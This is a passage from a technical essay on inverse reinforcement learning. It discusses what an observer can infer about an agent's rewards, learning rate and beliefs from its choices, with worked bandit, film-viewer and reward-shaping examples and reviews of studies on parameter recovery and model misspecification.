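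Reversing both signs changes nothing either, since β = −1 and v = −2 also give a product of 2. So even an observer who knows the form of the rule can't exclude the reversed explanation from the last section using choices alone. Researchers normally do this by allowing only positive values of β. This is reasonable for volunteers playing for money, but it assumes they are rational rather than inferring this from their choices.

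Researchers also tend to set v to 1, so the fitted β also reflects the size of the reward. If one group of volunteers has a fitted β of 4 and another a fitted β of 2, the first group may choose more consistently, or it may value the prize twice as much. Fitting α, β and v together does not distinguish these explanations. As *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* warns, when only two of three parameters affect the fit, the fitting program will usually return a random value for the third.

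The ratio of two reward values is easier to infer than either value alone. If the arms give two kinds of token, worth v₁ and v₂, the choices determine βv₁ and βv₂. Dividing one by the other cancels β and gives the tokens' relative value.

The noise in an agent's choices can be interpreted in several ways. Kang proves that two common models of a noisy agent produce the same behavior. In one, the agent's preferences fluctuate in ways the observer cannot see, and the agent always takes what it likes best at that moment. In the other, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Rawat and Rust describe a third approach, which treats the noise as error. In a bandit, all three lead to the Boltzmann formula, under which an agent choosing between two arms whose values of βQ differ by 1 picks the lower one 27% of the time. If those choices are errors, a helper should correct them, but if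 they reflect passing preferences, correcting them makes the agent worse off.

### Separating the learning rate from the size of the reward

Although β and v cannot be separated from each other, the learning rate α can be separated from their product, βv, after more than one reward. A fast learner with α = 0.5 and βv = 2 and a slow learner with α = 0.25 and βv = 4 both have βQ = α·βv = 1 after one rewarded choice, so each repeats the choice with a probability of 73%. After a second reward, βQ rises to 1 + 0.5(2 − 1) = 1.5 for the fast learner and 1 + 0.25(4 − 1) = 1.75 for the slow one, so their chances of choosing the arm again are 82% and 85%.

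The difference comes from how long each learner's past rewards keep their influence. After n choices of the same arm,

βQ = α·βv·[rₙ + (1 − α)·rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²·rₙ₋₂ + …].

The observer can infer α·βv from the effect of the latest reward, and α from how quickly older rewards lose their effect. Dividing α·βv by α gives βv. The latest reward adds 1 to βQ for both learners, but a reward from three choices earlier still adds 0.42 for the slow learner and only 0.13 for the fast one.

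The last column of the table gives the number of choices that would, on average, move an observer from even odds to 20 to 1 in favor of the fast learner, if the agent is the fast learner. Each choice is made after the same history.

| Outcomes on the chosen arm | Fast learner repeats | Slow learner repeats | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 73% | 73% | No number is enough |
| Reward, reward | 82% | 85% | About 680 |
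| Reward, no reward | 62% | 68% | About 420 |
| Five rewards | 87% | 95% | About 58 |

Long runs of rewards are informative because βQ approaches βv, which is twice as large for the slow learner. These figures are for an observer choosing between two candidates, and an observer who considers every possible pair of values needs more data.

The observer also has to use the choices one by one, because they cannot separate α from β using only the agent's overall score. In simulations of 1,000 trials with arms that paid off 20% and 80% of the time, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* found that α and β each affected how often the agent chose correctly, both early and late in the record.

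A longer record adds little information about the agent's starting estimates. Each time the agent chooses an arm, the influence of that arm's starting estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, so with α = 0.25 only 6% remains after ten choices of that arm. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, show that estimating the starting point in a richer model also requires more agents rather than more trials. If the starting estimates are unknown, the observer can also add the same constant to them and to the value of every outcome without changing any prediction.

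### Recovering the rule behind simulated play

Researchers test their fitting methods on simulated agents because a real person's true learning rate is unknown. In parameter recovery, they simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to its choices and compare the estimates with the true values. In model recovery, they simulate agents with different learning rules and check whether the fitting procedure selects the rule that produced each agent's choices.

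Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested whether four econometric approaches to studying how people learn in repeated games could recover the rule behind simulated play. All four had difficulty. Salmon (2004), in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, concludes from this result that the usual tests have little power to reject wrong models. The later paper also reports an experiment suggesting that players change their decision rule over time. If they do, an observer who assumes one fixed learning rule is using a misspecified model.

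Much of this research tries to distinguish reinforcement learning from belief learning. In these games, a reinforcement learner responds only to the payoffs it receives. A belief learner uses its opponents' past moves to estimate each action's payoff, so it gives payoffs it missed the same weight as payoffs it received. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, includes both as special cases. It gives each action an "attraction", which plays the role of Q. The parameter φ sets how much of an old attraction the agent retains, and λ plays the role of β. The parameter δ sets the weight on missed payoffs, which is 0 for reinforcement learning and 1 for belief learning.

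Ichimura and Bracht found a ridge in the likelihood, the function that measures how well each set of parameters fits the data. Along this ridge, the product of λ, the agent's sensitivity to payoffs, and δ, the weight it gives to missed payoffs, stays constant. This product is the effect of a missed payoff on the next choice, so an agent that is sensitive to payoffs but mostly ignores missed ones can resemble an agent that is less sensitive but gives missed payoffs more weight. Ichimura and Bracht also point out that if λ is zero, no other parameter can be identified. This matters in matching pennies, the game they study, in which one player wins if both choose the same side and the other wins if they differ. Standard theory predicts that both players choose each side half the time, as agents with λ = 0 would.

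James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the causes of Salmon's result by simulating EWA agents that bid in 50 successive auctions. In one setting, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a person bids against a randomly drawn price. After 50 rounds, the bid probabilities of a reinforcement learner with a long memory were statistically indistinguishable from those of a belief learner, over most of the range of the model's remaining parameter. Conversely, when James and Reagle gave agents with identical parameters new random draws, the agents' bid probabilities usually differed by their test.

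But their test compares bid probabilities at one moment and ignores the order of earlier bids. In the bandit, a snapshot after one reward likewise cannot separate the fast learner from the slow one, while a longer sequence can. James and Reagle's result is good evidence against relying on snapshots, but much weaker evidence that complete records would also fail.

Sample size also matters. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, notes that Salmon assumed 40 participants, which was common at the time, whereas some later experiments had around 1,000.

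### When the observer assumes the wrong reward

Xie's main concern is that economists who fit learning rules usually assume a payoff of $4 is worth exactly 4 to the player. If that assumption is wrong, a larger sample cannot fix the problem. It is wrong if players are averse to risk, and it can be wrong even if they are not, because they may not treat $0 as neutral. Suppose an unrewarded choice in the bandit is worth −0.5 to the agent instead of 0. After one such choice, the agent leans toward the other arm, whereas with a value of 0 its odds would stay even. So adding a constant to every reward can change how the agent learns. Xie proves that it makes no difference only if the agent updates chosen and unchosen actions in the same way.

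To measure how much a wrong assumption distorts the estimates, Xie simulated 500 pairs of players in a game with a safe action and a risky one. The safe action pays $4. The risky one pays $9 if both players choose it and $1 if only one does. Each pair played 50 times, and the simulated players valued m dollars at √m. The table shows the estimated weights on missed payoffs, averaged over 100 repetitions.

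| Assumed value of m dollars | Weight on lower missed payoffs (true value 0.5) | Weight on higher missed payoffs (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| √m (correct) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| m | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| √m + 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Unknown, estimated from the choices | 0.51 | 0.79 |

An observer who equates money with reward would wrongly conclude that these players care more about the bad payoffs they avoided than about the good ones they missed. This error about the learning rule comes entirely from misjudging the reward. Estimating the reward and the learning rule together removes nearly all the bias, and it recovers the values of $1, $4 and $9 as 0.99, 2.01 and 3.03, when the true values are 1, 2 and 3. However, it makes the estimated weight on lower missed payoffs less precise, raising its standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.14.

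Joint estimation works here because Xie resolves the ambiguities of the bandit with two assumptions. Xie sets λ to 1, which fixes the units of reward, and assumes that players prefer more money to less, which rules out the reversed explanation. The observer also knows the general form of the learning rule and sees every payoff.

Xie then applied the method to an experiment in which 864 students each played one of 12 games for 200 rounds. Xie analyzed the 463 students whose choices responded to their opponents' past moves, and rejected the assumption that money equals reward. Each extra unit of money was worth less than the one before, and a payoff of zero counted as a failure. The students carried over about 92% of the attraction of the action they had just chosen, but only about 25% of the attraction of the other action. The full model also predicted play in held-out games better than the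 simpler models did, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

But the estimates assume that all 463 students shared one learning rule and one way of valuing money. Xie cites economist Nathaniel Wilcox's finding that ignoring differences between people biases the results toward reinforcement learning. Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid this bias, but 200 choices per person may be too few for precise estimates.

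### Habits that look like optimism

Some recent psychological studies report excellent recovery. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a correlation of 0.948 between true and recovered learning rates in 200 simulated datasets, and its procedure identified the correct model every time. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports strong recovery for nearly all of 12 models of how people revise their beliefs, with no confusion between reinforcement learning and Bayesian models.

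Such tests can show that an experiment has enough trials to separate the models on the researchers' list, but they cannot detect a trade that the researchers excluded in advance. For example, if every simulated agent values the reward at 1, the tests can recover β perfectly even though β can still be traded for v.

Many experiments have found different learning rates for outcomes that are better than expected and outcomes that are worse, and people seem to learn more from the better ones. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, warn that this asymmetry can be a statistical artifact. It can appear when people tend to repeat their last choice, whatever its outcome, and the fitted model leaves this habit out.

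A habit can produce this artifact in the bandit. Suppose the fast learner, with α = 0.5 and βv = 2, also has a habit that raises the log-odds of the last chosen arm by 0.3. After a reward, the log-odds of repeating the choice are 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If the agent repeats it and gets nothing, they fall to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. An observer who ignores habits can reproduce both values with a learning rate of 0.65 for good outcomes and 0.38 for bad ones. The agent would then look like an optimist, although it learns at the same rate from good and bad outcomes.

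A different history, in which the agent's first choice goes unrewarded, separates the two explanations. The agent's estimates then stay at zero whatever its learning rates, so an optimist without a habit is equally likely to choose either arm next, while the agent with the habit repeats its choice 57% of the time. The test works only if the observer knows that getting nothing is worth zero to the agent, because a small positive value would also encourage repetition.

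Sugawara and Katahira combined unequal learning rates and a repetition habit in one hybrid model, and their simulations showed that fitting this model can identify which process produced the data. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* applies a hybrid model to people who kept choosing an avatar that rarely responded positively to them. As the title indicates, the study attributes their persistence to habit. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about what they wanted, although an observer might infer from them that these people especially valued the avatar's rare approval.

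### Disliking the result or expecting the wrong one

An agent that plans ahead also has beliefs about what its actions lead to, and an observer can explain the same choices with different combinations of beliefs and preferences. Suppose a film viewer chooses between a comedy worth 1 for certain and a thriller worth v if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If the viewer believes the thriller will be good with probability p, the choice depends only on β and the product p·v.

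A pessimist thinks that only 20% of thrillers are good but would value a good one at 4. A lukewarm viewer thinks that 80% are good but values a good one at only 1. Both expect 0.8 from a thriller, and with β = 5 both choose it 27% of the time. Suppose both then learn from a source they trust that 60% of thrillers are good. The pessimist's expected value rises to 2.4, so they choose the thriller more than 99% of the time. The lukewarm viewer's expected value falls to 0.6, so they choose it 12% of the time. To help them, a film service should give the pessimist better information but let the lukewarm viewer keep choosing comedies.

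Other changes affect the two viewers identically. If the comedies improve, for example, each viewer's choice still depends on the same expected value of 0.8 for the thriller. Rawat and Rust cite general results showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold no matter how the observer resolves the ambiguity.

In longer problems, the beliefs greatly outnumber the observations. In the earlier film example, four free transition probabilities and a discount factor would raise the number of unknowns from four to nine, while the policy still provides only two numbers. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from the record. They often assume a value for the discount factor as well.

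Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and it is especially doubtful for a learner, whose beliefs may start out wrong and change with each experience. They note that a model can instead treat the agent's current beliefs as part of the state. The observer must then also know or infer the initial beliefs and the learning rule that revises them. The tennis study assumed the reward was known and inferred the servers' beliefs, but it also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

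Michael Herman and colleagues proposed a method in 2016 that estimates rewards and transition probabilities together. Ordinary IRL often learns the transitions first and the reward afterward, which works badly when the record contains few transitions. Their method makes better use of scarce data by also treating the agent's choices as evidence about the transitions, since an agent that knows its environment tends to choose actions that lead where it wants to go. But if the observer uses a single set of transition probabilities to explain both what happened and what the agent expected, a learner's false beliefs will distort the inferred reward.

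The observer can also measure beliefs directly. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter had players state their beliefs and paid them under a proper scoring rule, which is designed to make honest probabilities the most profitable answer. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted choices, and changes in choices from one round to the next, far better than a reinforcement-learning model or EWA. The comparison favors the stated-belief model because it has information the other two lack, but it still shows that the players' past moves and payoffs left out much of what they believed. The method also assumes that the players' goals include earning money, because a scoring rule encourages honest answers only from players who want the money.

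## What learning reveals that settled behavior hides

Giles and Chan found that in some small simulated problems a learner was more informative than an expert, even though the learner's starting estimates and changing beliefs give the observer more to work out. The idea that learning might help the observer is older. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that Stuart Russell, in the 1998 paper that introduced IRL to artificial intelligence, asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

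### Apples and bananas

Giles and Chan's example has two actions, A and B. Action A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and B does the reverse. The observer sees each action and each fruit, knows ε, and starts with even odds on which fruit the agent prefers. The agent acts twice. To put numbers on this, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 to the agent and the other fruit −1, and the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

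A settled agent knows what the actions do. If it prefers apples, A is worth (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε and B is worth the negative of that, a gap of 2(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 the gap is 1.6, so the agent picks A 83% of the time. An agent that prefers bananas picks B 83% of the time. Once the observer has seen the action, seeing the fruit adds no information about the agent, because the fruit depends only on the action and on luck.

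A learner starts with a reward estimate of zero for both actions, then updates each estimate to the average reward from that action. Its first choice is equally likely to be either action, so it reveals nothing. Suppose it picks A and gets a banana. If it likes bananas, its estimate for A rises to 1 and it repeats A with a probability of 73%. If it likes apples, the estimate falls to −1 and the probability is 27%. An observer who sees the agent repeat A can therefore be 73% confident that it prefers bananas. The calculation is the same for any first action and fruit, and it does not involve ε.

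The table compares the two agents by mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty. One bit would settle the question completely.

| Chance of the unexpected fruit (ε) | Settled agent picks the better action | Bits from two choices, settled agent | Bits from two choices, learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
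| 0.4 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

At ε = 0.5, the actions have no influence on the fruit. The settled agent has learned this and chooses at random, so the observer stays at even odds no matter how many choices it sees. An agent that is still learning mistakenly credits its action with a fruit that came by chance, and its response shows which fruit it wanted. With experience, both of its averages approach zero, and the observer learns less and less from later choices.

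The observer must see the fruit to benefit from this, because at ε = 0.5 apple-lovers and banana-lovers both repeat their first action half the time. It must also know how the agent learns, since a reversed learning rule would reverse the conclusion.

### Three sets of simulations

Giles and Chan next built a problem with four states, three actions and four candidate reward functions, one chosen arbitrarily and the other three shaped versions of it. A settled Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under all four, so observing such an agent leaves each at its prior probability of 25%. The learner used direct evaluation, which moves each estimate toward the total discounted reward that followed the action. In 10 runs of 500 trajectories each, with β = 5, the observer's probability for the true reward function converged to 1.

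The second problem is a 5 × 5 grid with one hole and two reward squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate pairs of values. The agent sometimes slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Giles and Chan ran 150 simulations and averaged over slip probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A Q-learner was more informative than a settled agent at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10. More slipping made the settled agent less informative, as in the fruit example, but seemed to make the Q-learner more informative, perhaps because slower learning left more changes to observe.

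The final experiment ran 200 simulations of 200 trajectories each on random problems with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate reward functions. The observer learned more from a single trajectory of the settled agent than from one of the Q-learner's. But it learned more in total from the Q-learner's trajectories, and in most cases this advantage appeared within the first 30.

Giles and Chan explain this by treating trajectories as answers to questions about the agent's rewards. The settled agent keeps answering the same question, how to act nearly optimally. That answer is very informative, but repeating it eventually adds nothing. The learner, by changing its behavior, answers many less informative questions about how much it liked each trajectory so far. In the random problems, a higher β even reduced the total information, because near-optimal trajectories reveal little about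 the rewards elsewhere.

The settled agent is therefore better to watch when it chooses consistently and its actions reliably produce their outcomes, or when the observer will see only a few trajectories. These comparisons also favor the learner because the observer knew the learning rule, β and the starting estimates exactly. The results thus measure how much information the behavior contains, and an observer who knew less would extract less of it.

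### What exploration and bias add

Guo and colleagues prove a related result for bandits, where the observer sees only the agent's choices. An expert always pulls the best arm, so its choices don't show how much worse the other arms are. A learner has to try the other arms, and when it stops pulling one depends on how bad that arm is.

An agent that learns by successive elimination, for example, tries all remaining arms in turn and drops any arm whose average reward is at least 2√(2 log T / t) below the leader's, where T is the planned number of rounds and t is the number of times it has tried each arm. With T = 10,000, an arm dropped after 1,000 tries is about 0.27 worse than the best one, while an arm dropped after 4,000 is only about 0.14 worse.

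For this rule and one other, Guo and colleagues give estimates that become exact as the record grows. They also prove that no method can make the error in the estimate for an arm shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the agent pulls that arm. A more efficient learner pulls bad arms less often, so its behavior reveals less about them.

Some learners reveal almost nothing. For example, if an agent picks arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average, its choices show which arm won but not by how much. The observer also has to learn the details of the rule, because Guo and colleagues show that estimates based only on the number of times each arm was pulled need not converge to the truth.

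Settled agents with biases can be informative for a similar reason. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a rational driver who merges and stays in lane whether or not they value speed, and a short-sighted driver who starts to pass on the right only if they value speed. In simulations of eight kinds of bias, using random problems with 64 candidate reward functions, seven made the agent more informative than a perfectly rational one at some strength of the bias, provided that the observer modeled the bias correctly. Learning is one of several departures from optimal behavior that can make an agent's actions depend more on what it wants.

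### The role of starting expectations

A learner's behavior can distinguish shaped rewards from the original ones, even though shaping leaves settled behavior unchanged. For the film viewer from the first section, for example, the original rewards give 1 for staying on the thriller page. The shaped rewards give 0 for staying there and 1 for switching to that page from the comedies.

Suppose, as before, that the viewer's estimates all start at zero, with α = 1/2 and β = 1. After an evening of staying on the thriller page, a viewer with the original rewards has a 62% probability of staying again. With the shaped rewards, the probability is 50% because the estimate for staying remains at zero. The two viewers eventually settle into the same habits, but they behave differently while they are learning.

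The routes differ only because both viewers start from zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners. One receives shaped rewards. The other receives the original rewards but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to all its estimates in each state s. If the first learner's estimates are Q, the second learner's are Q + Φ. Suppose both take action a in state s, receive the original reward r and move to s′. The first learner also receives the shaping term, so it changes its estimate in proportion to

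[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

and the second changes its estimate in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

where each maximum is over the actions b.

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so we can take it outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount, and the learners' estimates still differ by Φ before the next step. A Boltzmann-rational learner compares estimates only within a state, so the extra Φ(s) never affects its choices.

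In the film example, Φ is 0 on the comedy page and 2 on the thriller page. The second learner is then a viewer with the original rewards who initially expects 2 from either action on the thriller page. If the viewer stays there one evening, the target is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, which the viewer already expected, so the estimate does not change. The viewer stays the next evening with probability 50%, just like the viewer with shaped rewards.

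The same record therefore fits both a viewer with ordinary tastes and high hopes for the thriller page and a viewer with unusual tastes and no expectations. An observer who does not know the starting estimates faces the full shaping ambiguity again. Giles and Chan avoided this by giving their observer the starting estimates, which were zero. Wiewiora says the equivalence extends to other temporal-difference methods, the family of learning rules that includes Q-learning. Direct evaluation is an extreme member of this family.

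*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", because both learners must have the same sequence of experiences. That requirement matters to an engineer who trains two programs separately, but an observer compares two explanations of a single record, so the experiences are the same in both.

The equivalence also limits how much a longer record can help. Shaping has the same effect on behavior as a change in the agent's starting estimates. The influence of those estimates fades with experience, so most of the evidence for or against shaping comes early in the record.

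### The cost of the wrong model

Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the agent is learning. In the grid with β = 2, they had the observer treat a Q-learner as settled in one test and a settled agent as a Q-learner in another. In both cases, the observer's probability for the true reward function was barely above its 4% prior after 181 trajectories.

An observer who assumes a learner's behavior is settled makes the worst inferences from early trajectories and better ones as the learner converges. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them, but rehearsal also removes changes in behavior that can be informative.

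A smaller error in the assumed learning rule did less damage. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the rule is Q-learning, which uses the agent's estimate of the next state's value, and at λ = 1 it is direct evaluation, which uses the rewards that actually followed. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. The observer did as badly as one who ignored learning only when its assumed λ was very far from the true value.

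A probability of 20% is five times the prior, but it can still leave 80% for the wrong candidates. The test also varied only λ. The observer knew β, the step sizes and the starting estimates, and Wiewiora's theorem implies that a mistake about the starting estimates could mislead it. If the film viewer has the original rewards but starts with a high estimate for the thriller page, an observer who assumes the estimates start at zero will favor the shaped rewards, because they predict the record better than the true ones do.

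Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar pattern for settled agents with biases. Treating a biased agent as rational apart from random noise could leave the observer with worse estimates than its prior. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, gave better results than assuming noisy rationality.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. An observer who misses this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the observer infers the opposite of the true reward. An observer could make the same mistake about a film viewer who has never opened the thriller page.

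### Which mistakes are harmless?

Simulations can test only some of the ways an observer might be wrong. Skalse and Abate ask in general which wrong models still lead to the right reward. Let g be the function that turns the agent's reward function into data, and let f be the observer's model of g. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward function. f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. "Equivalent" can mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

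The full definition adds that f and g must differ, that f must be able to produce any data that g produces, and that f must identify the reward up to equivalence when it is correct. If f meets this last condition, Skalse and Abate prove that it is robust to a different function g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R,

where t turns each reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, a mistake about the agent is harmless if it has the same effect on the data as a harmless change to the reward. For example, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

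The table gives their results for the three standard models of a settled agent. They exclude trivially small problems.

| Observer's model | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Only a wrong β | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only a wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |
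| Optimal | None | None |

Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees low regret. They prove that even a tiny mistake of either kind can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more on this scale, which they consider very large.

The film viewer shows why a tiny error in γ can matter. Suppose the viewer is Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.51 and the observer assumes 0.50. Some reward function close to the original fits the viewer's choices under the observer's assumption, and so does any shaped version of it. If the potential is 1,000 on the thriller page and 0 on the comedy page, the shaping terms have no effect on the viewer's choices at γ = 0.50, but at γ = 0.51 they leave a penalty of 10 for every evening that ends on the thriller page.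 This outweighs the reward of 1 for watching a thriller, so the observer would conclude that the viewer should avoid thrillers.

This candidate includes rewards as low as −1,000, so an observer who knows β and knows that every evening is worth between −10 and 10 could reject it. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how often a method with sensible limits on the reward would fail so badly.

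Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a reward function close to the true one explains the agent's behavior, the inferred reward does about as well in new environments as the agent itself, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

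### Applying the theory to learners

Skalse and Abate's results for the three standard models assume that the agent's policy never changes, so they do not cover learners. Their definitions are broader, because f and g can return any kind of data, including the complete record of an agent's learning. The definitions therefore have some consequences that Skalse and Abate do not state.

A model of a settled agent cannot produce data in which choice probabilities change with experience. It therefore fails the requirement that f can produce any data that g produces, and is not robust to learning. The definition does not specify how large the resulting errors will be, but the grid simulations show that they can cancel almost everything the observer would have learned.

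Wrong starting estimates can be less harmful. By Wiewiora's theorem, a learner with reward function R and starting estimates Φ produces the same data as a learner that starts at zero and receives a shaped version of R. In symbols, g(R) = f(t(R)), where g maps rewards to data for the first learner, f does so for the zero-start learner, and t is the shaping. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies. So if an observer could identify that ranking when the learner really does start at zero, it will still get the ranking right when it wrongly assumes a zero start. It can recommend the right films as long as the service stays the same, but its forecast may fail if the thrillers disappear.

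This protection covers only expectations that raise or lower all the estimates in a state equally. But a friend's praise for comedies may make staying on the comedy page look better than leaving it. No potential can reproduce that difference, because shaping treats all actions in a state alike. An observer who assumes the viewer started with no expectations may then mistake the effect of the friend's praise for a taste for comedies.

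## Assuming that each change is an improvement

The observers in the last section had to know the learning rule in detail, down to the starting estimates. A less demanding assumption is that the agent keeps getting better at obtaining what it wants. Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π under the agent's own reward function. Whenever the agent replaces a policy π₁ with π₂, the observer assumes that J(π₂) > J(π₁).

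*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version of the problem. In the paper's example, Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather while her friend Bob watches. Bob speaks no Japanese and cannot ask about the rules. But if he assumes that Alice's play improves over time, he may be able to infer her goal and find a strategy that beats both players.

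The assumption distinguishes between the two film viewers from the first section, who have opposite tastes and opposite learning rules but make the same choices. Suppose both choose at random on the first evening, so each has a 50% chance of a good evening. From the second evening on, both choose thrillers 70% of the time. The first viewer, who finds thrillers good on 70% of evenings and comedies on 30%, then has a good evening 58% of the time. The second viewer's chance falls from 50% to 42%, so the assumption rules out that viewer's combination of tastes and learning rule.

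This assumption works in general because expected reward is linear in the reward function. A change of policy that raises expected reward under R lowers it by the same amount under −R, so the observer can rule out −R. The observer can also rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since no change would be an improvement under it. With −R excluded, Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound no longer applies.

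Even if each change is an improvement, one of the degenerate explanations is still possible, namely that the agent only wants to do what its final policy does. Such an agent will improve by its own standards as it approaches that policy. More generally, each change gives the observer one inequality that the reward function must satisfy, and many reward functions may satisfy them all. To infer more, the observer has to assume something about how the agent improves.

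### Soft policy improvement

An agent can improve its policy by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest Q-value under its current policy. But the new policy usually has no randomness, whereas real learners keep exploring. Jacq and colleagues therefore assume that the agent maximizes reward plus η times the entropy of its policy. Entropy is −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

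With this bonus, the value of an action under policy π₁ is its soft Q-value,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Q(s′, a′) − η ln π₁(a′ | s′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π₁ takes there. A soft policy improvement replaces π₁ with

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/η) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/η), where the sum runs over all actions b.

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/η.

An observer who knows both policies can run the calculation backward. Taking logarithms gives η ln π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − c(s), where c(s) is the same for every action. Reward shaping also lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so η ln π₂ is the soft Q-function of π₁ for a shaped version of the true reward. Putting it in place of Q in the first equation and solving for the reward gives

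r̄(s, a) = η ln π₂(a | s) + ηγ·E[KL(s′)].

KL(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π₁(a′ | s′) ln[π₁(a′ | s′)/π₂(a′ | s′)], which measures how much the agent has changed its policy in the next state. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ equals the true reward up to shaping and has the same optimal policy. The KL term corrects for the agent still learning. If the agent has stopped changing, the term is zero and r̄ is η ln π, the answer ordinary IRL gives for an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy.

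The formula excludes the reversed reading only because η is positive. Reversing the signs of both r and η also reverses the sign of Q, so Q/η and π₂ stay the same.

### Two small examples

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Let η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, and let the agent start by choosing at random. Both actions return the agent to the same state, so their soft Q-values differ by 1. After one soft improvement, the odds in favor of the better action are exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4, and the agent chooses it 88% of the time.

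The observer computes 0.5 × ln 0.88 = −0.06 for the better action and 0.5 × ln 0.12 = −1.06 for the other. The KL term adds 0.11 to both, which leaves their difference at 1, the correct value.

The KL term is the same for both actions, so the formula reduces to the logarithm of the second policy plus a constant, and the first policy has no effect on the inferred preference. In this problem, a single soft improvement takes the agent to its best policy, so watching it learn gives no more information than watching it afterward.

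With more states, the first policy does matter. Suppose the film viewer has the original rewards on the comedy page (C) and the thriller page (T), with γ = 0.5 and η = 1, and again starts at random.

| | C, stay | C, switch | T, stay | T, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second policy | 44% | 56% | 78% | 22% |
| r̄ | −0.82 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −1.50 |

The last row is the true reward shaped with a potential of 1.64 on the comedy page and 2.32 on the thriller page, although it looks nothing like the first row. If the observer had treated the second policy as settled and left out the KL term, removing the shaping would have given 0.91 for staying on T and −0.09 for switching from C. The KL correction is small here because the viewer's policy has changed only moderately.

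### What the observer must know

To recover the reward exactly, the observer needs two consecutive policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight η. A wrong η does little harm because it appears in both terms of the formula, so the error only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. Errors in γ or the transition probabilities do not reduce to a constant factor, and Skalse and Abate showed how serious they can be for settled agents.

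The observer can remove the shaping if it knows that the reward depends only on the state. It then looks for a state-only reward that matches r̄ when shaping is added. In a deterministic environment, this identifies the reward up to an added constant.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the exact soft Q-values of its current policy, but a learner with limited experience can only estimate them.

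### Grids and simulated robots

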